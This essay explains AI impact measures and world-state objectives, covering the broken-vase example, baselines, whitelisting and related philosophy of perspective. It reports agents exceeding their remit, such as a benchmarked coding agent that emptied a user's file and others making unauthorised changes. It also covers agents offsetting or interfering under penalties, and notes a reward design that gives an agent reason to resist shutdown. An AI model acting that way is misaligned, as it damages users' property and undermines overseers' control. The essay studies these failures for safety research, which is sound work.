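# Perspectival and absolute descriptions of the world in AI impact measures

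## Impact measures, world-state objectives and the question of perspective

An impact measure is a function that scores how much an AI system's action changes things. Designers add it to the system's objective as a penalty, so that the system chooses the plan that changes its surroundings less when two plans do the same job. A world-state objective is a goal defined on the state of the world rather than on the system's sensor readings. Both need a description of the world, because the penalty compares two situations and the goal specifies which situations count as success. It is an open question whether that description can be independent of any point of view or must be relative to some agent or observer.

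### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of ways machine learning systems cause accidents, gives the standard example. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room and rewards it only for that. A vase of water stands in the path, and going round takes longer, so the robot knocks the vase over. The robot has not malfunctioned, because its objective does not mention vases. A system that maximises such an objective will do any amount of damage to things the objective omits if that increases its reward even slightly.

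The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and furniture, and nobody can list everything. Amodei and colleagues compared this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. They also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This argument justifies penalising change without first asking whether a particular change is welcome.

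The problem now arises in software that people use, not only in imaginary robots. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent asked to append one file to another, using a script that could be run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent merged the files correctly and then emptied the source file, which prevented duplication but destroyed the contents of a file that the user had not asked it to touch. The frontier agents they tested completed 95% of tasks on average, but only 37% without the harm that the test looked for. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so the 37% does not show how often this happens in ordinary work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower rate for email, calendar and ticket tasks, with 11 language models making unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Those tasks also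 contained traps, many of them ambiguous requests where the agent should have asked first. The rate was 4.1% when the request was clear and the agent achieved the goal. *ClashBench* (2026), which tests whether agents succeed by interfering with other useful work on the same machine, cites the 2016 paper for its problem.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most work on impact measures uses the language of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the basic terms. The agent is the system that chooses, here the robot, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step the agent takes an action, such as rolling forward, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The state is the full condition of the environment at that moment, including a crack on the side of the vase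 that the camera cannot see. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the reward is a number that scores each step.

An agent that considered only the next reward would be short-sighted, so its objective is the sum of future rewards, usually discounted so that later ones count less. A value function gives the expected total from a state under a given policy. The Q-value, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) defines it, is the expected total if the agent takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards. A utility function is more general. It assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the policy with the highest average, weighted by probability.

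A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. The agent sees the state directly. Under partial observability, it sees only observations that depend on a hidden state, and different states can produce the same observation. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building. The agent then has to keep a belief, a set of probabilities over the states it might be in. To update that belief, it needs a world model, an internal model of its surroundings and how they change when it acts.

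In this scheme, the set of states is given in advance. Much of the early testing of impact measures took place in gridworlds, toy environments of a few dozen cells in which the programmer has listed every object, but nobody has such a list for a real environment like a living room.

### The penalty and its baseline

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

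total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state with which the measure compares the result of the agent's actions. The deviation measure d measures how far apart the two states are, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of deviation relative to the task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain why a penalty suits the problem better than a ban. An agent can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid breaking either, whereas a penalty of the right size gives the agent reason to go around the vase but still leaves the omelette worth making.

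An example with invented numbers shows what "the right size" involves. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each move. The direct route takes four moves and the detour six, so without a penalty the robot scores 6 by going through the vase and 4 by going round it. Now suppose the penalty counts each change once, including moving the box, which happens on either route. The robot will prefer the detour only if λ × d(vase) is more than 2, and it will move at all only if λ × d(box) is less than 4. A suitable λ therefore exists only if the measure scores the broken vase at more than half of the moved box. Otherwise, as the designer lowers λ from a high value, the robot goes straight from standing still to breaking the vase. Lindner and colleagues warn that this jump can also happen in practice, because the range of useful values can be narrow and a designer who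 lowers λ in fixed steps may skip over it.

The choice of baseline brings its own trouble. The simplest option is the starting state, the way things stood when the agent began. The vase was whole then, so breaking it costs the robot. But if the owner decides to throw the vase away, that is a departure from the starting state as well, and the robot now has a reason to stop her. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Penalties with the starting-state baseline led agents to push the sushi off the belt. (The effect did not appear under every measure. Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP that a simple penalty for irreversibility had no such result, because in that small world the agent could not restore the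 exact starting arrangement whatever it did.)

The inaction baseline avoids interference by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The owner would have thrown out her vase in that case too, so the robot is not penalized when she does. But this baseline can lead to offsetting. Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt, where it will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a one-time reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

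The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, it is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The designer has to add simulated futures to the comparison, because otherwise an agent could set a vase on the belt and incur no penalty when it breaks two steps later.

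Krakovna and colleagues preferred this stepwise version in a later revision of their 2018 paper, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, recommended going back to inaction from the start. In their example, an agent leaving for the shop opens the front door, and the wind will knock over and break a vase inside if the door stays open. The stepwise measure penalizes the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Closing it is also offsetting, but of a desirable kind. Krakovna told AXRP that the fault in the conveyor belt case lay more with the task reward, which should have been given for every moment the vase stays whole. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. They object to this fix partly because an agent that keeps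 receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

Doing nothing is also harder to define outside a toy world. A robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive, as Amodei and colleagues observed, and a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. Lindner and colleagues conclude from such cases that a baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues, however, meant the baseline to represent what happens by default, good or bad, in order to filter out events that the agent did not cause.

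### Goals about the world and goals about sensor readings

A cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess can earn it by switching off its camera. Amodei and colleagues used this example for a different kind of accident, in which the system satisfies its objective literally but defeats its purpose. This can happen because the objective is a function of observations. A photograph of a vase taped over the lens would satisfy the goal "the camera shows an intact vase", but it would not help achieve the goal "the vase is intact", which is a function of the state.

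Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a related gap into the test environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, the agent's visible reward is 50 points for reaching a goal square, minus one point for every step. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts a further 5 points if the agent leaves a box stuck against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. The researchers could write down the hidden score because they had made the world and knew every cell of it. They argue that outside such worlds, a function of this kind exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that neither the designer nor the agent has access to it.

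Partial observability adds a further difficulty. An agent with cameras must use its world model to form a belief about the state, because it cannot access the state directly. To aim at keeping a vase intact, it must aim at whatever represents the vase in that model, if anything does.

### One broken vase, three descriptions

Suppose that the robot has knocked the vase over, and ask a physicist, the robot and the owner how much has changed.

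The physicist reports that half a kilogram of ceramic has gone from one piece to about forty, some water has spread across the floor, and a little energy has turned into heat. No atoms are missing, and the robot moved far more matter when it carried the box.

The robot might measure the change by what it can still do, which is roughly the idea behind attainable utility measures. It moves boxes and has never needed a vase, so it has lost almost nothing, and its path is now clear. A robot that also arranged flowers would have lost something important.

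The owner says that the vase was her grandmother's and that she cannot replace it. If it had been one of six from a supermarket, the physicist's and the robot's reports would be the same, but she would only mention being annoyed about the carpet.

They may agree on every fact, yet the penalty depends on whom the designer listens to. In the invented example, a suitable λ existed only if the broken vase scored more than half as much as the moved box. If the score is the mass displaced and the box weighs 20 kilograms, the vase scores far less than half, and no value of λ will protect it. It scores well over half if the measure is what the owner has lost. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with a chemical plant whose controller pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The controller will choose a small quantity of poison over a large quantity of oxygen, even though it measures the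 mass accurately.

The physicist's report also reflects a choice, because somebody decided to report mass and the number of pieces. It is natural to think of it as neutral and of the other two as points of view on it, since physics is the obvious place to look for what the philosopher A. W. Moore calls an absolute representation, one whose content can be combined with that of any other possible representation by simple addition. Designers of impact measures seldom cite philosophers on this subject, so the connection is an inference. Amodei and colleagues noticed that a spinning fan is either an unchanging part of the room or a source of constant change, depending on how the designer represents the state.

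Current benchmarks avoid the difficulty by checking whether changes were authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts any change outside a list of authorised ones, whatever its size, and treats that list as an explicit default that others might draw up differently. This works for office software, where someone can write the list in advance, but not for the vase, which is in danger only because nobody thought to mention it.

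A world-state objective has the same difficulty, since "keep the vase intact" assumes a description of the world that includes vases, and the physicist's description need not include any. The penalty depends on two numbers, one for the vase and one for the box, and we have to decide whose description should supply them.

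## What philosophers mean by absolute and perspectival descriptions

The physicist's report on the broken vase seems less tied to anyone in particular than the other two reports. A visitor who knew nothing about the robot's job or the owner's grandmother could still count and weigh the fragments. Several philosophers have tried to say what would make a description free of any point of view, and whether it would leave something out. The applications of their work to robots and vases below are inferences.

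### Williams's absolute conception and Nagel's view from nowhere

The British philosopher Bernard Williams started from the thought that "Knowledge is of what is there anyway". The line comes from his 1978 book on Descartes, and Moore (2009), in *Realism and the Absolute Conception*, treats it as the classic expression of Williams's realism. Two people might know different things about a room because one stands at the door and the other at the window. The room was there before either of them looked, so Williams thought it should be possible to form a wider picture, containing the room and both people, that explains why each sees what they see. Someone could widen the picture again to allow for the peculiarities of human eyes, and so on. He called the limit of this process the absolute conception of the world, which depends as little as possible on the perspective of whoever holds it.

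The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who rejected the idea, collected Williams's main passages on it in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, a chapter of his 1992 book *Renewing Philosophy*. Williams required two things of an absolute conception. Any investigators should be able to arrive at it, even if they are very unlike human beings, and it should help to explain how people came to have both it and their more partial views. Putnam illustrates the second requirement with an example from optics. Elmer, standing on a hill, and Ermintrude look tiny to each other. A description of their sizes, their positions and the light explains both impressions without adopting either person's point of view.

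Williams expected a perfected physics to do the same for the world as a whole. Its description would include mass, charge and extension but not colour, because creatures with different eyes might have no concept of green. He still thought people know that grass is green, but that they know it from a human point of view. He had in mind agreement between whole species of scientists, which is much broader than the convergence researchers look for between trained AI models.

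Thomas Nagel gave a similar ideal its best-known name in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which the AI researcher Abram Demski has since borrowed in writing about objectives. For Nagel, a person becomes more objective in stages. For example, someone puts a cold hand into a basin of water and finds the water hot. They then notice that their hand was cold, and form a new view that covers the water, the hand and why the water felt hot. Each stage relies less on the person's own make-up and position. Nagel was more doubtful than Williams about the result of this process. He thought that the most objective view would omit what an experience is like for the creature having it, and he denied that such a view could capture all of reality.

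### Moore's test of simple addition

A. W. Moore replaced these images with a test. He defines a representation as anything that has content and is true or false because of that content, such as a belief or an assertion. The test is whether a representation can be combined with every other possible representation by simple addition. Absolute representations can, but a perspectival one may need its point of view eliminated first.

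In Moore's example, one person says "I am English" and another says "I am German". Both may be right, but nobody can combine their statements by saying "I am English and I am German". To combine them, someone has to replace each "I" with an expression that identifies the person who said it.

The test covers more than pronouns. In *The Metaphysics of Perspective*, Moore imagines truly saying "It is humid" on 25 June and "It is snowing" on 25 December. Combining them into "It is humid and it is snowing" does not convey what made each statement true. He thinks colour works the same way, since "Lemons are yellow" cannot simply be added to a true report from a creature whose senses are incompatible with human vision.

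Jerry Fodor, reviewing Moore's book *Points of View* (1997) in the London Review of Books, objected to grouping such cases together. The content of "it's raining" depends on where and when someone says it, but there is a fact about whether it is raining. "Red is warmer than green" is different, because it may be true for one person and false for another, or there may be no fact of the matter. A report on the vase could be called perspectival in either sense. "The vase is within my reach" depends on who is speaking but not on anyone's taste, whereas "the vase is beautiful" does depend on taste.

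Under Moore's test, a description also does not count as absolute just because it uses physical terms. Moore expects absolute representations to use such terms, but only because he takes this to be part of what defines physics, or an instruction to physicists. A report that gives the vase's mass in kilograms therefore has to pass the test like any other.

### The Basic Argument

Moore defends the possibility of absolute representations with what he calls the Basic Argument. Fodor's review gives an informal version. A step-by-step reconstruction might go as follows.

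1. Representations are of what is there anyway. All points of view are views of a single world, and true representations are true because of how that world is. Moore calls this the Basic Assumption.
2. True representations of a single world cannot really contradict each other, whatever points of view they come from.
3. It must therefore be possible, at least in principle, to integrate them in one account that shows how all of them are true.
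4. An account that integrated representations from every point of view would not be from any of those points of view.
5. Absolute representations are therefore possible.

Fodor's version covers the first three steps. The fourth, which links them to the conclusion, is open to doubt because the account that integrates two views might itself be a view from a wider perspective. Fodor suggests that one perspective could remain at the end, that of rational inquirers in general. Moore allows for something similar in *The Metaphysics of Perspective*. Perhaps what makes a perspectival representation true can always be conveyed from some other point of view, but never from no point of view at all.

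Some philosophers reject the Basic Assumption because they hold that tense is real, in a sense that Moore takes seriously but rejects. On their view, the fact that it is humid today can be conveyed only today. Someone who says tomorrow that it was humid yesterday will convey a different, related fact. Reality then breaks up into separate temporal worlds, and no single account covers them all. Fodor mentions the historian of science Thomas Kuhn as a source of another version, in which scientists with radically different theories live in different worlds.

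Moore thinks he can answer every argument against absolute representations except those that reject the Basic Assumption. He concedes an impasse over those, because the two sides share no premise that either could use to persuade the other. He thinks the two sides might be reconciled by a form of transcendental idealism, the doctrine descended from Kant that people can know the world only as it is for beings who represent it. All representations would then be from a point of view at a "transcendent" level, but the Basic Argument would still hold at the ordinary level. Fodor found this intolerable, partly because Moore accepts that any attempt to state the doctrine produces nonsense. Fodor thought objectivity was much easier to achieve, and gave the example that his cat has long whiskers whether or not anyone is looking.

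The impasse may matter less for impact measures than for metaphysics. A penalty that compares what happened with a baseline already presupposes that the robot, the designer and the owner are in one room and that something happened there. A designer who rejected the Basic Assumption would struggle to say what the penalty compares. But even if the rest of the argument works, a designer who accepts the assumption learns only that an absolute description is possible. The argument doesn't explain how to write one or give any reason to think that a robot could use it.

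### Perspectival representations of facts that are not perspectival

Moore argues that the distinction between absolute and perspectival applies only to representations, not to what they represent. He therefore rejects as incoherent the idea that perspectival representations are true because of perspectival facts, a special class of facts that exist only from some point of view.

*Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract*, a paper that classifies theories of perspective, describes two people sitting opposite each other in a restaurant. A fork lies to the left of the plate for one and to the right for the other, which the paper calls a harmless contradiction. One way to resolve it is to treat "left" as a relation between the fork, the plate and a diner, so that a single arrangement of all three makes both reports true. The paper calls this epistemic perspectivism. Moore's claim rules out what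 the paper calls ontic perspectivism, the view that the relative facts are irreducible and exist alongside any absolute ones.

If he is right, the robot and the owner represent the same facts about the broken vase differently when one reports no loss and the other reports a terrible one. The dependence on a point of view is then a feature of the measure, which a designer can change.

Moore accepts that nobody can refer to a particular thing from no point of view, which is a problem for anyone who wants an objective about a particular vase. It also seems to threaten his thesis that any fact can be conveyed from no point of view, because many facts concern particular things, such as the fact that the earth is 93 million miles from the sun. He answers that a general statement could convey this fact by describing a type of planet that the earth fits and a type of star that the sun fits, and giving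 the distance between any such planet and such a star. A designer could likewise tell the robot to keep intact any object of kind K, with K specified so precisely that only the grandmother's vase fits. Someone, or the robot itself, would still have to recognise that the vase on the floor is of kind K.

### Putnam's objection and Williams's answer

Putnam attacked the second of Williams's demands, that the absolute conception should help to explain the partial views. Physics can in principle predict the marks people will make on paper and the noises they will utter, but in his chapter on Williams he argues that such a prediction does not explain how the marks and noises describe anything. Calling something a perspective on the world implies that it represents the world, and representation is not one of the quantities of physics. The same goes for economics, whose laws apply to things described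 in terms that physics lacks, such as supply and demand.

Williams could not easily reply that physics will one day define representation, because he agreed that it won't. He also doubted that the contents of psychological states, such as beliefs, are fully determinate. Putnam therefore asked whether the absolute conception was absolute only from a local human perspective, which would leave little of the original claim.

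Williams answered in a lecture published in 2000, which *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* (Putnam, 2001) quotes at length. He said he meant a representation as independent as possible of the local perspectives and idiosyncrasies of inquirers. He denied that he had ever wanted to describe the world without concepts, that he saw physics as the ultimate metaphysical truth, or that such a representation would be better than others for every purpose. He argued that people who want to understand their own activities need concepts rooted in their own culture and history, and could not replace these with concepts they might share with very different investigators.

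Putnam replied that he was objecting to Williams's definition of the absolute conception, and had never accused him of wanting description without concepts. Williams defines the absolute conception as what different investigators would converge in believing because that is how things are. Investigators converge only if they come to believe the same thing. So if the content of a belief is settled only relative to some scheme of interpretation, whether they have converged is also settled only relative to such a scheme. In an extreme case from the philosopher W. V. Quine, there is no fact about whether "Tabitha" refers to Quine's cat or to the whole cosmos minus the cat.

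The strength of this objection depends on how much the absolute conception has to cover. Putnam says he takes it to be a complete description of everything, including the relation between words and things. A more modest conception that described much of the world but left out meaning would avoid most of the objection, although Putnam's point about defining convergence would remain. An impact measure could use the modest kind if someone else supplied the link between its variables and vases. Putnam thinks physics cannot make that link, so a designer who writes a penalty in purely physical terms still has to make it in some other way.

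### The argument from quantum mechanics

Some physicists now say that even physics has no absolute descriptions. Their main example is Wigner's friend, a thought experiment from the 1960s. Alice measures a quantum system inside a sealed laboratory and gets a definite result. Bob, outside, applies standard quantum mechanics to the whole laboratory and concludes that Alice and the system are in a superposition, a combined state that includes every possible result. If the standard theory holds without exception, Bob's description reflects more than ignorance of what Alice saw, because his later measurements on the laboratory will fit the superposition and would come out differently if the laboratory were simply in the state she saw.

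In relational quantum mechanics, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed in 1996, the system has one state relative to Alice and a different one relative to Bob. Any physical system can be the observer, with or without a mind.

*Moderate Physical Perspectivalism* (Adlam 2024) distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from this. Strong physical perspectivalism holds that every fact about physical reality is relative to a perspective. Adlam defends the moderate version, which holds this only for empirically meaningful facts and accepts that there are also perspective-neutral facts. Empirically meaningful facts are those that describe what some realistic observer could experience.

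Adlam mainly argues that the Wigner's friend puzzle itself requires a neutral fact. It is paradoxical only because Alice's observations and Bob's are both supposed to obey quantum mechanics, which is a statement about how the two perspectives are related. She adds that if Alice could never learn anything about Bob's perspective, scientists could not share results, and science would lose its method. Strong perspectivalism also undermines the modesty that attracts people to it. The claim "There are features of reality that my perspective fails to grasp" cannot be a fact relative to my perspective, and Adlam finds no other perspective to which it could be relative.

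Not everyone accepts the relational reading. *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* lists interpretations in which measurement results are absolute, though these change the equations or add something to the theory. The scenario also requires that Bob be able to manipulate a whole laboratory as a quantum system, and even undo Alice's measurement. Nobody can do this to a living room with a vase in it. So quantum mechanics gives a designer little reason to think that the facts about the vase differ for the robot and the owner.

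The neutral facts Adlam accepts in her moderate view are abstract, like the equations of general relativity before anyone has chosen a frame of reference. To get a prediction that an observer could check, someone has to specify where the observer is. A robot with a neutral description of its surroundings would likewise need to know where it is before it could predict what it would observe.

### The shopper and the two gods

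John Perry described the everyday form of this problem in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time he went round. He then realised that he was the shopper he was looking for, and stopped to deal with the torn sack in his own trolley.

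Perry had believed all along that a shopper with a torn sack was making a mess. Adding the shopper's height, clothes and exact route to that belief would not have given him any reason to look in his own trolley. The thought "I am making a mess" changed his behaviour. The word "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who says it. Perry called it essential because no description of the shopper could replace it in explaining his behaviour unless he also believed that he was the person described.

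In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis imagined two gods who know every truth about their world that can be stated without taking a point of view. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows all of this, but neither knows which god he is, even though their description of the world is complete. Lewis concluded that to believe something is fundamentally to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the coldest mountain.

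Philosophers disagree about what this shows about the world. According to *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract*, some hold that indexical statements translate without loss into non-indexical ones, while others hold that beliefs about oneself are irreducible, largely because people need them to act. In the paper's example, someone has a full description of a person who must stop work for a meeting, but he stays put because he does not know that he is that person and that the time is now.

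Moore can accept these stories without giving up his thesis. He grants that people who knew only a complete history of the world, written without tenses, would not know what is happening now. But he thinks the history still conveys, in a good sense, what is happening now, because it includes the event. By the same reasoning, the gods' description conveys everything about both gods and is a complete account of the world, but a god could not use it to work out whether to reach for the manna. Similarly, a robot with a perfect map of a building, itself included, might not know which moving object on the map it was.

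### Three kinds of dependence

So far, "perspective" has referred to a seat at a table, a human eye, a scientific theory and a set of values. No philosopher mentioned above distinguishes these in quite the way that impact measures require, so the division below is new.

A description is position-dependent if it depends on who or where the describer is, or on what the describer can do from there. It is concept-dependent if it depends on the variables or categories in use, and interest-dependent if it depends on what some agent values. Every description uses some concepts, so a description counts as concept-dependent only if another, equally accurate set of concepts would give a different answer to the question at hand. The test for each kind of dependence is to change the relevant factor, keep the other two fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

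"The nearest star is 93 million miles away" is true on Earth and false on Mars, so it is position-dependent. Its truth does not depend on anyone's values, and if Williams is right that any competent investigators would arrive at concepts like distance, it is not concept-dependent either.

Whether a sealed jar of still air has changed in the past minute is concept-dependent only. It has not changed in terms of temperature and pressure, but it has changed enormously in terms of the positions of its molecules. Both answers are accurate for observers anywhere, and neither depends on anyone's wishes.

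For interest-dependence alone, take two complete outcomes, A and B, and suppose that the vase's owner prefers A. This ranking stays the same if the person reporting it moves to another city, or if somebody describes both outcomes in different variables. It changes if she stops caring about the vase. (This idealises her a little. Real people's preferences often shift with the wording of the question.)

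*Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* distinguishes concrete perspectives, which belong to things located in space and time, from abstract ones, such as conceptual schemes. This is close to the distinction between position and concept. Moore's treatment of conceptual schemes shows why the distinction matters. He concedes that if the concepts a person needs for a belief count as a point of view, then his thesis that every fact can be conveyed from no point of view is false. Removing "I" and "now" from a description is therefore a much smaller task than making it independent of all choice of concepts.

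In practice the kinds mix. The robot's report on the vase depends on its position, because it concerns what that robot can still do, and also on the robot's goals. The mixture of concepts and interests is harder to spot. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, explains what Williams called thick ethical concepts, such as infidelity. An accusation of infidelity is false if the accused broke no agreement, so it depends on the facts, but it also expresses an evaluation and gives people reasons to act. Putnam's chapter reports an argument from Iris Murdoch and John McDowell that nobody can separate the factual part from the evaluation. An outsider who studied how people use "cruel" without sharing their concerns would correctly call torture cruel, but would be baffled when those people called some apparent kindness a subtle form of cruelty.

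"Mess" and "damage" are milder words, but they seem to work similarly. A robot that had learned from clear cases would recognise broken glass as mess, but it might also tidy away a jigsaw that someone was still working on. A penalty on mess therefore depends on people's interests, even if its formula doesn't refer to anyone's values.

A description can depend on an agent without being perspectival in Moore's sense. If a vase's owner says "this vase is precious to me" and a robot says "this vase is worthless to me", the two statements cannot simply be added together. They can be if they are restated as "the vase is precious to its owner" and "the vase is worthless to the robot", at least once the speaker has found a neutral way to pick out the vase and the two parties. An impact measure can therefore be relative to an agent and still belong in a description from no point of view, provided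 that it specifies the agent. However, the robot could not learn from such a description alone that it is the agent in question.

### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

Moral philosophers use "relative" for yet another distinction, which concerns what someone has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains Nagel's version of it with a phone call. Suppose that a person has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. The principle behind the reason might be either of these:

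- If an action will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote it.
- If an action will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote it.

Here p stands for any person. Under the first principle, p would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call as much, so the reason is agent-neutral. The second principle refers to p in its condition, which makes the reason agent-relative. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, used them to distinguish moral theories that give everyone common aims from those that give different people different aims. Utilitarianism is agent-neutral in this sense, and egoism is agent-relative.

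Neither principle contains "I", "here" or "now", and a person can assert either of them anywhere, so an agent-relative reason need not involve a position-dependent description. Conversely, "The button on my left will make someone happy" is position-dependent but supplies an agent-neutral reason. Thomas (1997) connects the two subjects in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, using the contrast between absolute and perspectival representations to revise Amartya Sen's evaluator relativity, the idea that the value of a state of affairs can vary with the person assessing it. Thomas moves this idea from the theory of value to the theory of practical reasoning, which concerns what people should do.

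Two robots could describe a room in the same way and agree about how bad a broken vase is, yet have different reasons to act. If the first has the agent-neutral aim that as few vases break as possible, it has a reason to restrain the cat, and perhaps the owner. The second has the agent-relative aim of breaking as few vases as possible itself, so it can leave the cat alone. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a baseline to filter out events that the agent did not cause. A penalty that does this gives the robot an agent-relative aim, however it describes the vase.

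## Measuring impact as distance between world states

Once a designer has chosen a baseline, she still has to decide how to measure the distance between it and the actual state. The most direct way is to describe both states in the same terms and add up the differences:

d(s, s′) = w₁|f₁(s) − f₁(s′)| + w₂|f₂(s) − f₂(s′)| + …

Each f is a feature of the state, such as the room's temperature or whether the vase is intact, and each w is the weight the designer gives that feature. Amodei and colleagues warned that, as with the spinning fan, the result may depend heavily on how she represents the state and which distance she uses.

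### Forty pixels and four thousand

Suppose that a robot is working in a sunny room and the glare interferes with its camera. It can close the blinds, or it can move to a shaded corner, where it will knock over a vase. The designer gives every feature a weight of 1 and considers three ways of describing the room. One is a list of objects, with an entry for the vase (intact or broken) and an entry for the blinds (open or closed). Another is the image from a security camera, in which the vase is small and the window is large. The last is the object list again, with twelve extra entries for the positions of shards, which stay blank until there are shards to record. With invented numbers, the changes are:

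| Description | Breaking the vase | Closing the blinds |
|---|---|---|
| Object list | 1 entry | 1 entry |
| Camera image | 40 pixels | 4,000 pixels |
| Object list with shard positions | 13 entries | 1 entry |

If both plans earn the same task reward, a robot with the pixel penalty will break the vase, and a robot with the longer list will close the blinds. Changing λ makes no difference, because it multiplies both penalties.

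All three descriptions are accurate, and the room, the robot and the owner's wishes are the same in each. Which plan changes the room more therefore depends on the concepts used to describe the room. The pixel counts also depend on where the camera is, because a camera next to the vase might register 5,000 changed pixels when the vase breaks.

Each count is an ordinary fact, and a single account can include them all, so the example is no objection to absolute representations in Moore's sense. But the facts don't determine which count to use as the impact.

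The designer could fix the pixel measure by giving more weight to the pixels that show the vase. But she would have to know in advance that the vase matters, and an impact measure was supposed to make that unnecessary. Software has the same problem, even though a file system already lists its objects. Counting changed files would give a higher impact score to an agent that leaves 200 temporary files behind than to the coding agent in *VeriHarm-Bench* that emptied a user's source file, which was one file it should have left alone.

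### Turner's whitelist of object changes

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner began his work on impact with a measure that uses object lists. He called it whitelisting, a term from computer security for blocking everything except a few listed things.

The agent divides its surroundings into objects and assigns each one probabilities of belonging to various categories. It might be 90% confident that an object is a vase and 10% confident that it is a heap of shards. If those figures are reversed after the agent bumps into the object, 80 percentage points have moved from "vase" to "shards". The agent receives a proportional penalty unless the change from vase to shards is on the whitelist, which the designer can compile from examples of acceptable changes. Each entry has a direction, so allowing shards to become a vase doesn't allow the reverse. A symmetric distance penalises mending a vase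 as heavily as breaking one.

Turner compared a whitelisting agent with an ordinary Q-learning agent in 100 random gridworlds no larger than 5×5 cells. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent broke almost none, although it failed to finish up to 10 levels when he made its object recognition noisier. The result is encouraging, but the simulation provided the object categories, and they were the right ones for the damage that could occur.

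Turner himself gave examples of changes that the categories would miss. Passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive wipes the data, but the drive is still a drive. Or suppose the whitelist does not allow the agent to turn a floor into loose tiles. If the agent later comes to regard the floor as a collection of tiles, it can prise them up without changing any object's category. The measure also has trouble with objects that someone moves without altering. A designer might want to penalise putting a key out of reach, but "out of reach" is an indexical, like Perry's "I", so she would have to specify whose reach she meant.

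Whitelisting also leads an agent to interfere when other people make changes that are not on the list. Turner suggested a variant that replaces the categories with positions in a learned space of latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers and never observes directly. The penalty is the distance between an object's change and the nearest permitted one. The designer no longer has to choose the categories, but the measure depends on what the model has learned to treat as similar.

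### Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) were mainly concerned with a powerful AI that might take control of the world's resources. They note that everything anyone does or fails to do has a physical impact, because particles end up in different places and the differences grow with time. They want to rule out important impact, so they propose ignoring fine detail and asking a very large number of coarse questions about the world.

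The designer picks millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same if they agree on all of them.

The baseline is a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, the designer sends the activation signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, ¬X the event that it doesn't, and V_w the values that the variables take in world w. The penalty is

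R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Each possible combination of values has a probability when the AI is on and a probability when it is off. R is the largest gap between the two for any combination. The AI only estimates these probabilities, so nobody has to measure a billion variables.

Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the breadth of the list to make up for not knowing which harms to look for. An AI that took over the economy would disturb something on the list, even if nobody had foreseen how. The variables can also be rough. The Shanghai figure could be a signal on a particular wire, and in a world without a stock exchange the wire would carry noise. But the designer must leave out variables too closely tied to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. The measure would not register a broken vase in one living room unless the list included it.

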